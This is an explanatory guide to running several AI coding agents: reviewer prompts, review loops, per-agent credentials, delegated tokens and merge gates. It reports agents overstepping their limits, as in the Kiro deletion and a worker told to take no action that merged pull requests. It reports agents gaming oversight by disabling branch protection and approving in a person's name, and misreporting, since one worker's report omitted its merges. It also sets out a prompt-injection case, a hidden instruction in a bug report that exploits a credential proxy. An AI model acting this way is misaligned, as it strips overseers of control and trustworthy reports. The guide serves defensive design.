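| A code ending on 30 June, used at 23:30 server time that day | The shop refuses it, because it is 00:30 on 1 July in London |
| A code ending on 31 January, used at 23:30 server time that day | The shop accepts it, because it is also 23:30 in London |

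The third check would catch an implementer that had just added an hour to the server's time. The reviewer has to write temporary files to run any of the checks, but it doesn't need permission to push to the branch. The copy should contain no production passwords or customer data, because the reviewer will run unapproved code written by another agent. It's unclear how much Marta gains from letting the reviewer run commands, since Abdo and Brom's reviewer could only read and they didn't compare it with one that could do more.

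### An open question or a fixed list of defects

If the reviewer is told to "find the bugs in this change", it has to decide what counts as a bug. A fixed list of things to check makes reviews more uniform and reminds the reviewer of the team's past mistakes, but the reviewer may fail to mention defects that aren't on the list.

Abdo and Brom's reviewer worked from a fixed list, but they did not compare this with asking an open question. They cite an experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in which people inspecting requirements found more faults with scenarios aimed at particular classes of defect than with a general checklist or no method. This favours specific questions, though the experiment is very different from the one Marta would want.

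The reviewer also needs to be told that it may report no defects. Abdo and Brom's instructions described "no defect found" as the normal result, yet only five of the 111 unverified reports listed none. A reviewer that always reports something will keep a review loop going indefinitely unless the loop can end with minor findings still open.

Severity labels help only a little in telling real defects from false alarms. In Song's second experiment, reviewers from other developers labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Requiring the reviewer to give an input that triggers the defect is more useful, because the implementer or a program can then try it.

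A prompt for ticket 212 could combine a short list with one open question:

```
Task: shop-212, with the acceptance criteria from the board
Change: revision 4c1e, compared with 70ab

1. Does every acceptance criterion have a test that fails on the old code?
2. Are dates right in summer, in winter and on the days the clocks change?
3. Can this change alter a price or refund that the task does not mention?
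4. What else could make this change fail for a customer?

For each defect, give the file and line, an input that triggers it,
the expected result, the actual result, and whether it blocks the merge.
If you find no defect, report "no defect found".
```

The second and third questions are based on the shop's own risks. When a bug gets past the reviewer and reaches customers, Marta can add a question about that kind of bug. She should remove questions that never reveal a problem.

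### Who repairs the defects

Since the reviewer writes no code, either the implementer or a third agent has to make the repairs.

Cognition sends the findings back to the implementer, Devin, which has the user's instructions and can reject a finding that is out of scope or contradicts them. Yan considers this filtering essential, because without it the two agents can get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody wanted. However, the implementer might dismiss a valid finding because it wrote the code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models accept a correction to their own draft less often than a fresh model would when a program has verified that the correction is right. Across four models, the effect was weak or absent. The drafts were not code changes and the corrections were known to be right, so the result is only weak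 evidence that an implementer will judge debatable findings fairly.

A small team can let the implementer fix its own change, as long as it answers every finding in writing and a person makes the final decision on any it rejects. A separate fixer suits work split into many similar pieces, where the implementer's memory of one piece is of little use.

### The Bun port: two adversarial reviewers and a separate fixer

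The largest published example of a separate fixer is the port of the JavaScript program Bun from Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he organised it. Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig had memory bugs, such as using memory after releasing it, and Rust's compiler rejects many of these.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. All four were Claude sessions. The implementer saw the original Zig file and the rules for the port. The reviewers saw only the changed lines and had instructions to assume the code was wrong and look for reasons it would fail. Sumner calls this adversarial review.

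One bug they caught involved a pipe, a channel between two programs. The new code called a library function that closes the pipe a moment later, but Rust released the pipe's memory as soon as that block of code ended. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code compiled without errors. The reviewer suggested a fix that keeps the memory in place until the library has finished.

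Sumner tried the process on three files before he ran it on all 1,448. The full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a directory ran Git commands that hid or deleted one another's work. He banned those commands, split the agents into four groups of 16, and gave each group its own worktree. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and every line went through two reviewers and a fixer before an agent committed it.

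None of that code worked at first. In later rounds, agents fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, again with adversarial reviewers. Anthropic (2026), which owns Bun, adds in its guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that a third agent decides when two reviewers disagree. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the team adds a rule to the shared instructions and has the agents rewrite the affected files, instead of correcting each file separately. Anthropic also recommends cheaper models for the implementers and larger ones for the reviewers.

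The finished port passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge, but 19 regressions surfaced afterwards. Anthropic reports that the team has fixed them all. In July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which is some outside evidence that the port is in use.

It is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed. Sumner shows bugs they caught, but neither account gives the number of catches, false alarms or bugs that only the tests found, and nobody ported Bun without reviewers for comparison. Bun also had advantages that Marta's shop lacks. The old program defined the correct behaviour of the new one, and a test suite with about a million assertions could check it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model that did the work.

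### The review loop and its stopping rule

A repair produces a new head revision, which needs a review of its own. The agents therefore work in a loop, and a program has to decide when it ends:

```
cycle = 0
repeat:
    cycle = cycle + 1
    revision = head revision of the pull request
    run the tests on that revision
    start a new reviewer with the task and the revision
    if the tests pass and no blocking finding is open:
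        send the revision to the merge gate and stop
    if cycle = 3, or the implementer rejects a blocking finding:
        send the open findings to a person and stop
    the implementer answers each finding and pushes a new revision
```

In the first cycle for ticket 212, the reviewer examines 4c1e and finds that the winter test is missing. The implementer adds it in 9b7d. In the second cycle, the reviewer finds only a possible wrong time in the discount emails, which doesn't block the merge, so the loop ends and the note goes to Marta. The merge gate's rules determine whether the reviewer's verdict can then count as an approval.

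The limit of three cycles is a judgement, not a measured optimum. Yan reports that Cognition's agents often go through several cycles and find new bugs each time, which can take a while. Repeated reviews can also use many tokens. Abdo and Brom's workflow specified one review per document, but the orchestrator requested 51 more, according to the incomplete transcripts from three projects. Thirty of those followed a report with no blocking findings, and they used half of the reviewer's tokens. Six of the 30 found a new blocking problem, but the documents had changed since the earlier report, so those changes may have introduced the problems.

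For this reason, the loop above stops after the first review that has no blocking findings. For code that handles payments, Marta might require a second clean review, preferably from a different model.

Dhruv and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether to put an agent's limits in code or in its prompt. In their physics project, an author agent translated files and a reviewer agent checked them, for at most five cycles. They ran this loop in two programs, their own CodeScribe and Claude Code. CodeScribe enforces the limits in code. It counts the author agent's model calls and commands, rejects commands that are not on a list, and protects files the agent may not edit. In Claude Code, the same rules were only in the prompt. They also ran a larger team in Claude Code, with many author agents working in parallel and one agent combining their work.

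| Arrangement | Where the limits were | Runs | Cost per translated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and reviewer, CodeScribe | In code | 8 | $0.95 to $2.09 |
| Author and reviewer, Claude Code | In the prompt | 3 | $1.12 to $1.88 |
| Parallel team, Claude Code | In the prompt | 3 | $1.98 to $2.91 |

Author agents frequently exceeded their limits in the Claude Code loop, but none did in CodeScribe. Abdo and Brom cite 67 repetitions against a limit of 30. These were calls to the model within one author agent's turn, not review cycles.

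With Claude Opus 5 in every role, the CodeScribe loop cost about $1 per file, compared with $2.91 for the parallel team. The two programs differed in more than their limits, since CodeScribe also controlled how much text each call to the model contained. Enforcement also had a drawback. Claude Sonnet 5 kept issuing commands that failed or that CodeScribe rejected, and it finished only three files per run, compared with 12 to 15 for Opus. Dhruv and colleagues did not run an author agent without a reviewer, so their results support enforced limits and a simple loop but don't show what the reviewer added.

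CodeScribe's loop ends without a final review if the author reports that the work is complete. That is tolerable in the physics project, where a numerical check and a person's approval still follow. In Marta's shop, an implementer could use the same rule to skip its reviewer, so a claim of completion should start a review.

The program that starts the agents should keep the cycle count on the board, in a field that no agent can edit. If the orchestrator kept track of cycles in its own context, it could lose the count when that context is summarized, or restart it from one. The count should carry over to any new pull request for the same ticket. Otherwise, an implementer could get three more cycles by closing the first pull request and opening another.

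## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

Many of the controls described so far compare names. The board accepts a submission for ticket 212 only from its owner, and GitHub rejects an approval from the account that opened the pull request. These checks do little if every agent logs in as Marta. Each agent needs its own identity, or one for its role, and a token for that identity. A token is a secret string that lets its holder act under an identity, within certain limits and usually for a limited time.

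### What a shared login prevents

Suppose all the agents share one token from Marta's account, and impl-1 starts deleting other agents' branches. The platform's log shows only that "marta" deleted them. She can revoke the token, but that also stops every other agent. She couldn't have limited the damage in advance, because a shared token must have every permission that any agent needs. The reviewer only needs to read code, but it can also change main because the integrator has to.

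Even so, sharing credentials is common. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the practice and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

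Giving an agent its own account protects little if the agent can still find the login it used before. An agent that runs on Marta's laptop under her user account can read her SSH keys and the settings files where command-line tools keep their tokens. She should run each agent in a container that holds the agent's credentials and none of hers.

### One identity per team, role or session

Marta can choose how many agents share an identity.

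| Identity | What the log shows | What revoking it stops | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's login | Marta | Marta and all her agents | Nothing extra until something goes wrong |
| One bot account | An agent, but not which one | All the agents | One key to store and replace, and perhaps a paid seat on the platform |
| One account per role | An implementer, a reviewer and so on | Every agent in that role | Four keys and four sets of permissions to keep up to date |
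| One identity per session | The exact session | That session | A program that issues and logs credentials whenever an agent starts |

Most of the cost of giving each agent its own identity is staff time. If each of ten tickets needs two implementer sessions and two reviews, the team runs 40 sessions, plus one each for the orchestrator and the integrator. Registering 42 accounts by hand for one batch of tickets would be impractical.

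A good compromise is four accounts, one per role, with each session getting its own token under its role's account. The platform's log then records the role, and a separate log records which session received which token. Marta can revoke one session's token without stopping the others. She also has to maintain the program that issues the tokens, because no agent can start work while it is down.

### Issuing a token on GitHub

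On GitHub, a role's account can be a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Marta sets it up once:

1. She registers an app called shop-implementer and chooses the most it may ever do, which is to read and write code and pull requests.
2. She installs the app on the shop's repository.
3. She creates a private key for the app and gives it to the issuing program. The key never enters an agent's container.

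The issuing program then repeats four steps for each session. For impl-3, which claims ticket 212 at 09:30, they are:

1. The program signs a short message with the private key, which proves to GitHub that the request comes from the app.
2. It requests an installation token, a temporary token for the repositories on which Marta installed the app, and narrows it as shown below.
3. GitHub returns a token that expires at 10:30. The program logs the time, the session and the task, and passes the token to impl-3.
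4. The program revokes the token when the session ends. If the session is still running at 10:30, the program has to request another token.

```json
{
  "repositories": ["shop"],
  "permissions": { "contents": "write", "pull_requests": "write" }
}
```

Narrowing the token matters because the defaults are broad. Without the first line, the token covers every repository the installation can reach, according to AprovanLabs' copy of GitHub's documentation, *Create an installation access token for an app*. The tool fnox, which fetches such tokens, also defaults to all of the installation's permissions, according to its manual page, *GitHub App*. Its duration setting is 15 minutes, but the manual warns that the tokens last about an hour regardless.

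Short token lifetimes limit the harm from a leak. If a 90-day token leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for 45 days on average. For a one-hour token, the average is 30 minutes. Short lifetimes don't help if the private key leaks too, because whoever has the key can create new tokens. The same applies to a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that some systems issue to renew short-lived tokens.

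All five implementers appear on GitHub as the same app. To find out which session pushed a commit, Marta has to look up the branch name on the board and the token in the log of the program that issued it. She can't rely on Git's author field because an agent can set it to anything.

### Permissions for the four roles

Each role's credential should carry only what its work requires.

| Role | Code on GitHub | Pull requests | Work board |
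|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read | Read | Create tasks and propose owners |
| Implementer | Write, but not to main | Open, update and answer comments | Claim, renew, release and submit its own task |
| Reviewer | Read | Comment and give a verdict | Ask for changes |
| Integrator | Write, including to main | Merge | Mark a task accepted after the merge |

None of the four can change the repository's settings, the merge rules or the acceptance criteria, and none can read production passwords.

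GitHub's permissions are coarser than the ones in this table. The permission to write code covers every branch and includes merging, so a narrow token isn't enough to keep an implementer out of main. Marta also needs a branch rule that lets only the integrator change main. The permission to write pull requests lets a reviewer open them as well as comment on them, but the reviewer can't push any changes to propose without write access to the code.

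The files that configure continuous integration need separate protection. An app that works with GitHub Actions, GitHub's continuous integration service, must use a person's token with the "workflow" scope to change them. Marta should never issue that scope to an agent. The scope doesn't cover ordinary scripts that the tests call, so the branch rule should require a person's approval for changes to those scripts.

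The private keys need the most care. If all four are on Marta's laptop, a program that can read her files can sign as both the implementer and the reviewer, which defeats the purpose of Saltzer and Schroeder's two separately held keys. Owen could run the issuing program for the reviewer, so that neither developer controls both sides of a review.

### Identities between services

GitHub tokens work only on GitHub, but impl-3 also has to reach the board and perhaps a test database. Giving it a password for each service means placing several secrets in its container before it starts. Workload identity avoids this. The infrastructure checks what a running program (a workload) is, then gives it a name.

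Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, list SPIFFE as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. In the shop, it could work as follows:

1. Owen registers a rule. A container built from the implementer's image and labelled impl-3 receives the name `spiffe://shop.example/implementer/impl-3`.
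2. The container starts and requests an identity from the SPIRE process on the same machine, without presenting a password.
3. SPIRE checks with the container platform which image and label the caller has, and compares them with the rule. This check is known as attestation.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with that name and a private key, and replaces both before they expire.
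5. When the agent connects to the board, the board verifies the certificate and makes the caller prove that it has the key.

Because of the last step, a copied certificate is useless without the private key. GitHub's installation token lacks this protection. It is a bearer token, so anybody who copies it can use it until it expires. NIST recommends a similar protection for other tokens, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the caller must sign each request with a key that matches the token.

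Attestation establishes which program is running, but not whether the model is following the right instructions, so an implementer that has read a malicious ticket still gets its certificate. For five agents on one machine, SPIRE is probably more than the shop needs, and the issuing program could hand out tokens for the board directly. SPIRE makes more sense as the number of services and machines grows.

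### A token that names the agent and the person

The certificate identifies impl-3 but not the person it works for. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service, has an extension that can identify both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can express impersonation, where the service that receives it treats impl-3 as Marta and cannot tell them apart, or delegation, where the token names both.

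After Marta has logged in and approved ticket 212, the issuing program sends the shop's token server two tokens. The subject token represents Marta and the actor token represents impl-3. The server checks that both are valid and that impl-3 may act for her. Her own token can include a field called `may_act` that lists who may. The server then returns a signed token with this content:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
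  "aud": "board.shop.example",
  "sub": "marta",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/implementer/impl-3" },
  "scope": "task:read task:submit",
  "task": "shop-212",
  "iat": 1781512200,
  "exp": 1781514000
}
```

The `sub` field names the person and `act`, short for actor, names the agent. `iss` identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the only service that should accept it, so the test database should reject a copy. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:30 and 10:00 in London on 15 June 2026. The shop added the `task` field, which the board can use to reject a submission for any other ticket.

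If the orchestrator passed Marta's authority on to the agent, the token can hold a second `act` field inside the first. The outer field names the agent now acting, and the inner field names the orchestrator. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only.

Such a token shows that the server allowed impl-3 to act for Marta on this ticket for half an hour, but not that she would approve of everything impl-3 did in that time.

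### Allowing only what both may do

A token can name two parties, but the service that receives it still has to decide what they may do together. The safest rule permits an action only if both parties may take it and the token covers it:

permitted actions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ token's scope

The symbol ∩ stands for what the sets have in common. Suppose the shop has a second repository for payments. Owen may read it but Marta may not, and the implementers have access because they sometimes work for Owen.

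| Action | Marta | Implementer | Implementer acting for Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the branch for ticket 212 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge into main | Yes | No | No |
| Read the payments repository | No | Yes | No |

Without the rule, Marta could read the payments code simply by asking an agent to summarise it.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, recommends the same rule for agents that do a task for one person, in the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He says an agent that does a job for the whole business should run under its own identity alone, with permissions limited to that job. In the shop, an implementer would carry the name of whoever approved its ticket, while the integrator, which merges everyone's changes, would run as itself.

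### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, a GitHub competitor, has built the rule into its own agents. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a single token that identifies both the service account that does the work and the person who requested it. GitLab's *Composite Identity* guide for developers explains that the service account owns the token and that the token's scope includes the person, in a form such as `user:123`.

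When a user starts an agent, GitLab gives it the more restrictive of two roles: the user's or the service account's. If the user is a Maintainer and the service account is a Developer, the agent works as a Developer. It can access only projects that both the user and the service account can access. According to GitLab (2025), the rule also applies to individual items, so an agent can't read a confidential issue that its service account can't read, even if the user can.

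The combined access may still be wider than the task requires. An agent working on the shop can also open the payments project if Marta and the service account both have access to it, even if she has never used the agent there. GitHub's token for one repository is narrower.

Composite identity doesn't cover GitLab's agent chat, either on the website or in code editors. Scheduled runs also aren't tied to a person, so only the service account's role limits what they can do. A nightly clean-up agent therefore needs a more carefully restricted account than an agent that Marta starts herself.

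On GitLab, the service account makes the commits, but the person who prompted the agent is listed as the author of the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). Audit standards such as SOC 2 typically require separation of duties, and GitLab treats prompting an agent as equivalent to writing the code. Because Marta is listed as the author, a rule against self-approval can apply to her. On GitHub, the pull request comes from shop-implementer's account, so Marta could approve a change she had requested herself unless the team's merge rule prevents it.

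GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about which of the two names is the primary author. The current page lists the person as the primary author and the service account as the secondary one, while GitLab's help text for its Amazon Q integration reverses them. A team should run one small task and check which name appears on the commit, the merge request and the audit log before it writes a rule that depends on either name.

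### Inherited permissions: the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a system used by Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage.

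Amazon rejected the report's emphasis on AI. It attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the event was much smaller than the report implied. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

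The two accounts agree that the change went through because permissions were too broad, and disagree mainly about what to blame. Neither includes the agent's log or the role's list of permissions, so outsiders can't judge whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a misconfigured role is dangerous with any tool, but an agent that inherits the role gets the same excessive permissions. If Kiro had been limited to a narrower role of its own, the rule that both the engineer and the agent must have permission would have blocked the deletion, unless somebody had misconfigured Kiro's role as well.

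Thakker suggests separate permissions for proposing an infrastructure change and for applying it. An agent can then prepare the change and show its expected effects, but applying it requires the same review as a person's change. He also mentions agents on one engineer's account that spent about $500,000 on cloud services in roughly 36 hours. He doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story, but it illustrates why an agent's account needs a spending limit as well as narrow permissions.

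### Credential proxies and the confused deputy

Even a short-lived token can leak if the agent prints it in a log or pastes it into a comment. A credential proxy prevents this because the agent sends its requests to the proxy without a token, and the proxy adds one before forwarding them. This also helps with older services that accept only a permanent key, since the agent never sees the key.

The proxy introduces a different risk. It can become a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a customer's bug report contains a hidden instruction to copy the payments code into a comment, and an implementer follows it. If the proxy adds its token to every GitHub request, it will fetch the payments code for the implementer, even though the implementer never held a token for that repository.

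The proxy therefore has to verify which agent is calling and compare each request with that agent's task.

| Request from impl-3 | Proxy that checks only the destination | Proxy that also checks the task |
|---|---|---|
| Push to 212-claim-2 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Push to the branch for ticket 215 | Allows it | Refuses |
| Read the payments repository | Allows it | Refuses |
| Comment on its own pull request, with a customer's address in the text | Allows it | Allows it |

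The proxy can also check fencing numbers before it forwards a push. The risk in the last row remains because the agent has a legitimate reason to comment and the proxy can't reliably recognise every piece of private data. Keeping customer data out of the implementer's container is better protection.

Thakker has seen proxies fail in other ways. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the receiving service's log, just as they would with a shared login. If the proxy passes the caller's own token on to further services, a thief has more places to steal it. And if secrets are stored on the same machine as the agent, the agent may be able to access them.

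Marta could have the proxy ask her about every unusual request, but she would soon stop reading the questions. NIST compares this to attacks that send a stream of login prompts until the victim approves one. It is better for the proxy to refuse most out-of-scope requests automatically and ask her only about the few that could do serious harm.

### What the standards bodies have settled

RFC 8693, a finished specification on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), leaves gaps for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications don't represent a delegated actor consistently across different kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address the lack of common rules for how each service should preserve and check the earlier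 links in a chain such as Marta to orchestrator to implementer. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, proposals that lapse after six months unless someone renews or adopts them.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in, has mostly described problems so far. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, its white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists agents that act for several users among the open questions. For example, if the shop's integrator combines a change of Marta's with one of Owen's and repairs a conflict between them, a token with a single `sub` field can't name both people. In its March 2026 reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have built.

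In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked how to identify agents and how to tie their actions to a person's authorisation. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference that the paper drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

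*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and colleagues (2026), followed on 27 October with ten principles for agents. Agents should have identities separate from the people they work for, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles also include a log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its planned guide with worked examples. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI).

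Support for giving each agent its own credentials is broad, but some of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds support among companies that responded to a separate NIST request, including Okta and Cloudflare, which sell identity and access products. Vendors' survey figures on how many companies lack such credentials deserve the same caution. Neither the responses nor the surveys measure how many incidents separate identities prevent.

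The missing standards matter most when a token passes between organisations. Marta's shop runs both its token server and its board, so it can decide for itself what the `act` and `task` fields mean. If it later connects an outside company's agent, the two companies will have to agree in writing on what those fields mean and who can revoke the agent's access at night.

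## Setting the rule that decides what may be merged

Once the agents have their own accounts, GitHub can distinguish their approvals from Owen's. The shop still has to decide which approvals and tests a change needs before it enters main, and who may alter that rule. Manji's study of his own company, Bashi AI, where agents did most of the merging, documents a merge gate in detail. Those agents didn't have their own accounts, so the study also shows which problems a gate can't solve by itself.

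### Approvals that agents gave in the lead's name

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos. Prospective clients asked how it protects those documents, so the company began preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a company's controls. SOC 2's criterion for managing changes, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't prescribe review by two people. Manji, the technical lead, chose to meet it by requiring each change to the main and production branches to have approval from an account other than the author's and to pass a check named "test".

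The engineering team was him and two engineers. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account, which had administrator rights. He set up one session to act as orchestrator and run the merges, and another to review the engineers' pull requests and submit approvals through his account.

For the study he compared GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with the transcripts saved on his machine. He associates 657 of them with agents; 229 carried an explicit agent mark, and the other 428 came from his account, where agent sessions opened nearly all the pull requests. From 28 September, when the team began working under the rule, his account approved 86 pull requests, not counting automatic dependency updates, and an agent session submitted every approval.

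The team stopped making exceptions on 3 October. All 263 merges into main from then until the cutoff satisfied the rule.

| Whose approval the merge rested on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with agent marks | 57 |
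| Only the lead's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, without marks | 14 |

The last two rows show the 71 merges whose only approval was submitted by an agent. The lead made some decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and he left others to sessions with instructions to review adversarially. He didn't record which were which, so anywhere from none to all of the 71 could have been merged without a human decision. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

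The other 192 merges don't prove that a person read the code either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. No transcripts from the engineers' machines were available to confirm this, and Manji manages the engineers, which may have affected their answers.

Public repositories have a similar gap. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 agent pull requests by who started and who approved them. Manji reports that they noted that logs record who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

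### Checking a merge against the records

GitHub is supposed to enforce the rule, but an administrator can switch enforcement off, and it applies only to the branches the team has chosen. Manji therefore used the underlying records to recompute whether each merge met the rule. His test, which he calls the core gate property, requires an approval by someone other than the author and a passing check, both before the merge and on the exact revision merged. A program can test this in six steps.

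1. Look up the pull request's author, its head revision and the time of the merge.
2. Find the approvals of that exact revision that other accounts gave before the merge.
3. Discard any approval that GitHub has dismissed, or that the same reviewer replaced with another review before the merge.
4. Find every run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge, including repeated runs.
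5. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.
6. Pass the merge if at least one approval remains and the check in step 5 succeeded. Otherwise, record which condition failed.

The approval and the check both refer to the last commit on the pull request's branch, even if the team merges by squashing, which combines the branch's commits into a single new commit on main. Step 4 has to request all the runs because GitHub's interface returns only the latest by default, which could hide an earlier failure.

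If the shop merged 9b7d for ticket 212, an approval of 4c1e would not satisfy step 2. A test that passed on 9b7d five minutes after the merge would not satisfy step 4, even though the code turned out to be fine.

| Period and destination | Merges | Merges with the property |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, main | 263 | 263 |
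| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

Before 28 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. But the required test check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges in that period.

The whole calculation took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it every night. It tests the evidence for a merge, and it accepts the 71 agent-submitted approvals like any others. The result's reliability also depends on the quality of the required check, whose contents changed during the study.

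### Eight pull requests on 14 October

One command caused the six failures after 3 October. Agents had built a redesign of the website as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. Only the lowest, number 1337, was due to merge into main. One engineer approved all eight within about ten minutes, finishing at 17:15 UTC, and wrote at least 459 characters about each.

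As planned in its notes, the orchestrator started a loop at 17:16:43 that merged the upper seven into one another from the top down, which took 58 seconds. Manji's records let us apply the property to each merge.

| Pull request | Merged | Approval names the merged revision | Check on that revision started | Has the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1345 | 17:16:47 | Yes | 16:21:21 | Yes |
| 1344 | 17:16:56 | No | 17:27:29 | No |
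| 1343 | 17:17:06 | No | 17:26:08 | No |
| 1342 | 17:17:15 | No | 17:25:00 | No |
| 1340 | 17:17:25 | No | 17:28:21 | No |
| 1339 | 17:17:34 | No | 17:28:53 | No |
| 1338 | 17:17:45 | No | 17:28:40 | No |
| 1337 (into main) | 18:06:44 | Yes | 18:06:05 | Yes |

Merging 1345 added a commit to 1344's branch, which gave 1344 a new head revision nine seconds before it was merged. The engineer had approved the previous revision, and no test had run on the new one. The same thing then happened down the rest of the chain. All six late checks eventually passed.

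GitHub enforced no rules here because the team had protected only the main and production branches. The protection worked when the combined change reached pull request 1337, where GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new revision at 17:51:59, and the check passed 14 seconds before the merge.

The six merges broke no rule, because the company had deliberately exempted working branches from its control. But they left a misleading history that makes the technical lead appear to have merged six changes on outdated approvals. The final approval also covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files at once, and the record doesn't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual ones.

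### When agents could switch the gate off

The failures before 3 October were more serious because most of them involved the main branch. On 25 September one agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session removed it, and that session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

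From 30 September, during an emergency security fix that the team had recorded, the merge script did much the same before each merge. Of the 18 merges without the property between 28 September and 2 October, 14 received an approval afterwards and four never did. Manji describes nearly all of them as violations under deliberate exceptions, so the agents weren't necessarily disobeying anyone. But every change to the protection settings that he found in the transcripts came from an agent session, and the same login could both submit an approval and suspend the approval requirement.

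With enforcement off, the merge script was the only remaining control, and on 1 October it failed. Someone or some process had rerun a failed job, and the script then read the pull request's combined status, a summary of several checks, instead of the required check on the head revision. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. The change log recorded all four as green, although three had a completed test run that had failed and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

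The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may have been harmless. The script now looks up the named check on the head revision and requires it to have succeeded. If GitHub had been enforcing its rule at the time, it would have caught the error independently.

Written instructions alone did not prevent unauthorized merges. In August a worker told to research and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The worker's report didn't mention this, so the team learned of it from a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October the team wrote down 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. A mechanism fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text. Manji classified them with a model's help and without a second coder, so the split is approximate.

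### Settings for each weakness

GitHub has settings that address most of these problems. Manji lists them but had used only some by the end of his study.

| Weakness | Setting | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is for an older revision | Dismiss approvals when new commits arrive | In use; dismissed 106 approvals after 28 September |
| Administrators can skip the rule | Apply the rule to administrators | In use; no suspensions found after 3 October |
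| A merge script trusts a summary | Read the named check on the head revision | In use after 1 October |
| An agent's approval counts | Require approval by a code owner who is a person | Not tested |
| Somebody approves their own late addition | Require another person to approve the last push | Not tested |
| Agents merge through other branches | Protect the intermediate branches too | Not tested |
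| Two changes pass separately and fail together | Merge queue | Prepared, not switched on |
| Agents change the protection settings | Let only people change them | Not tested |

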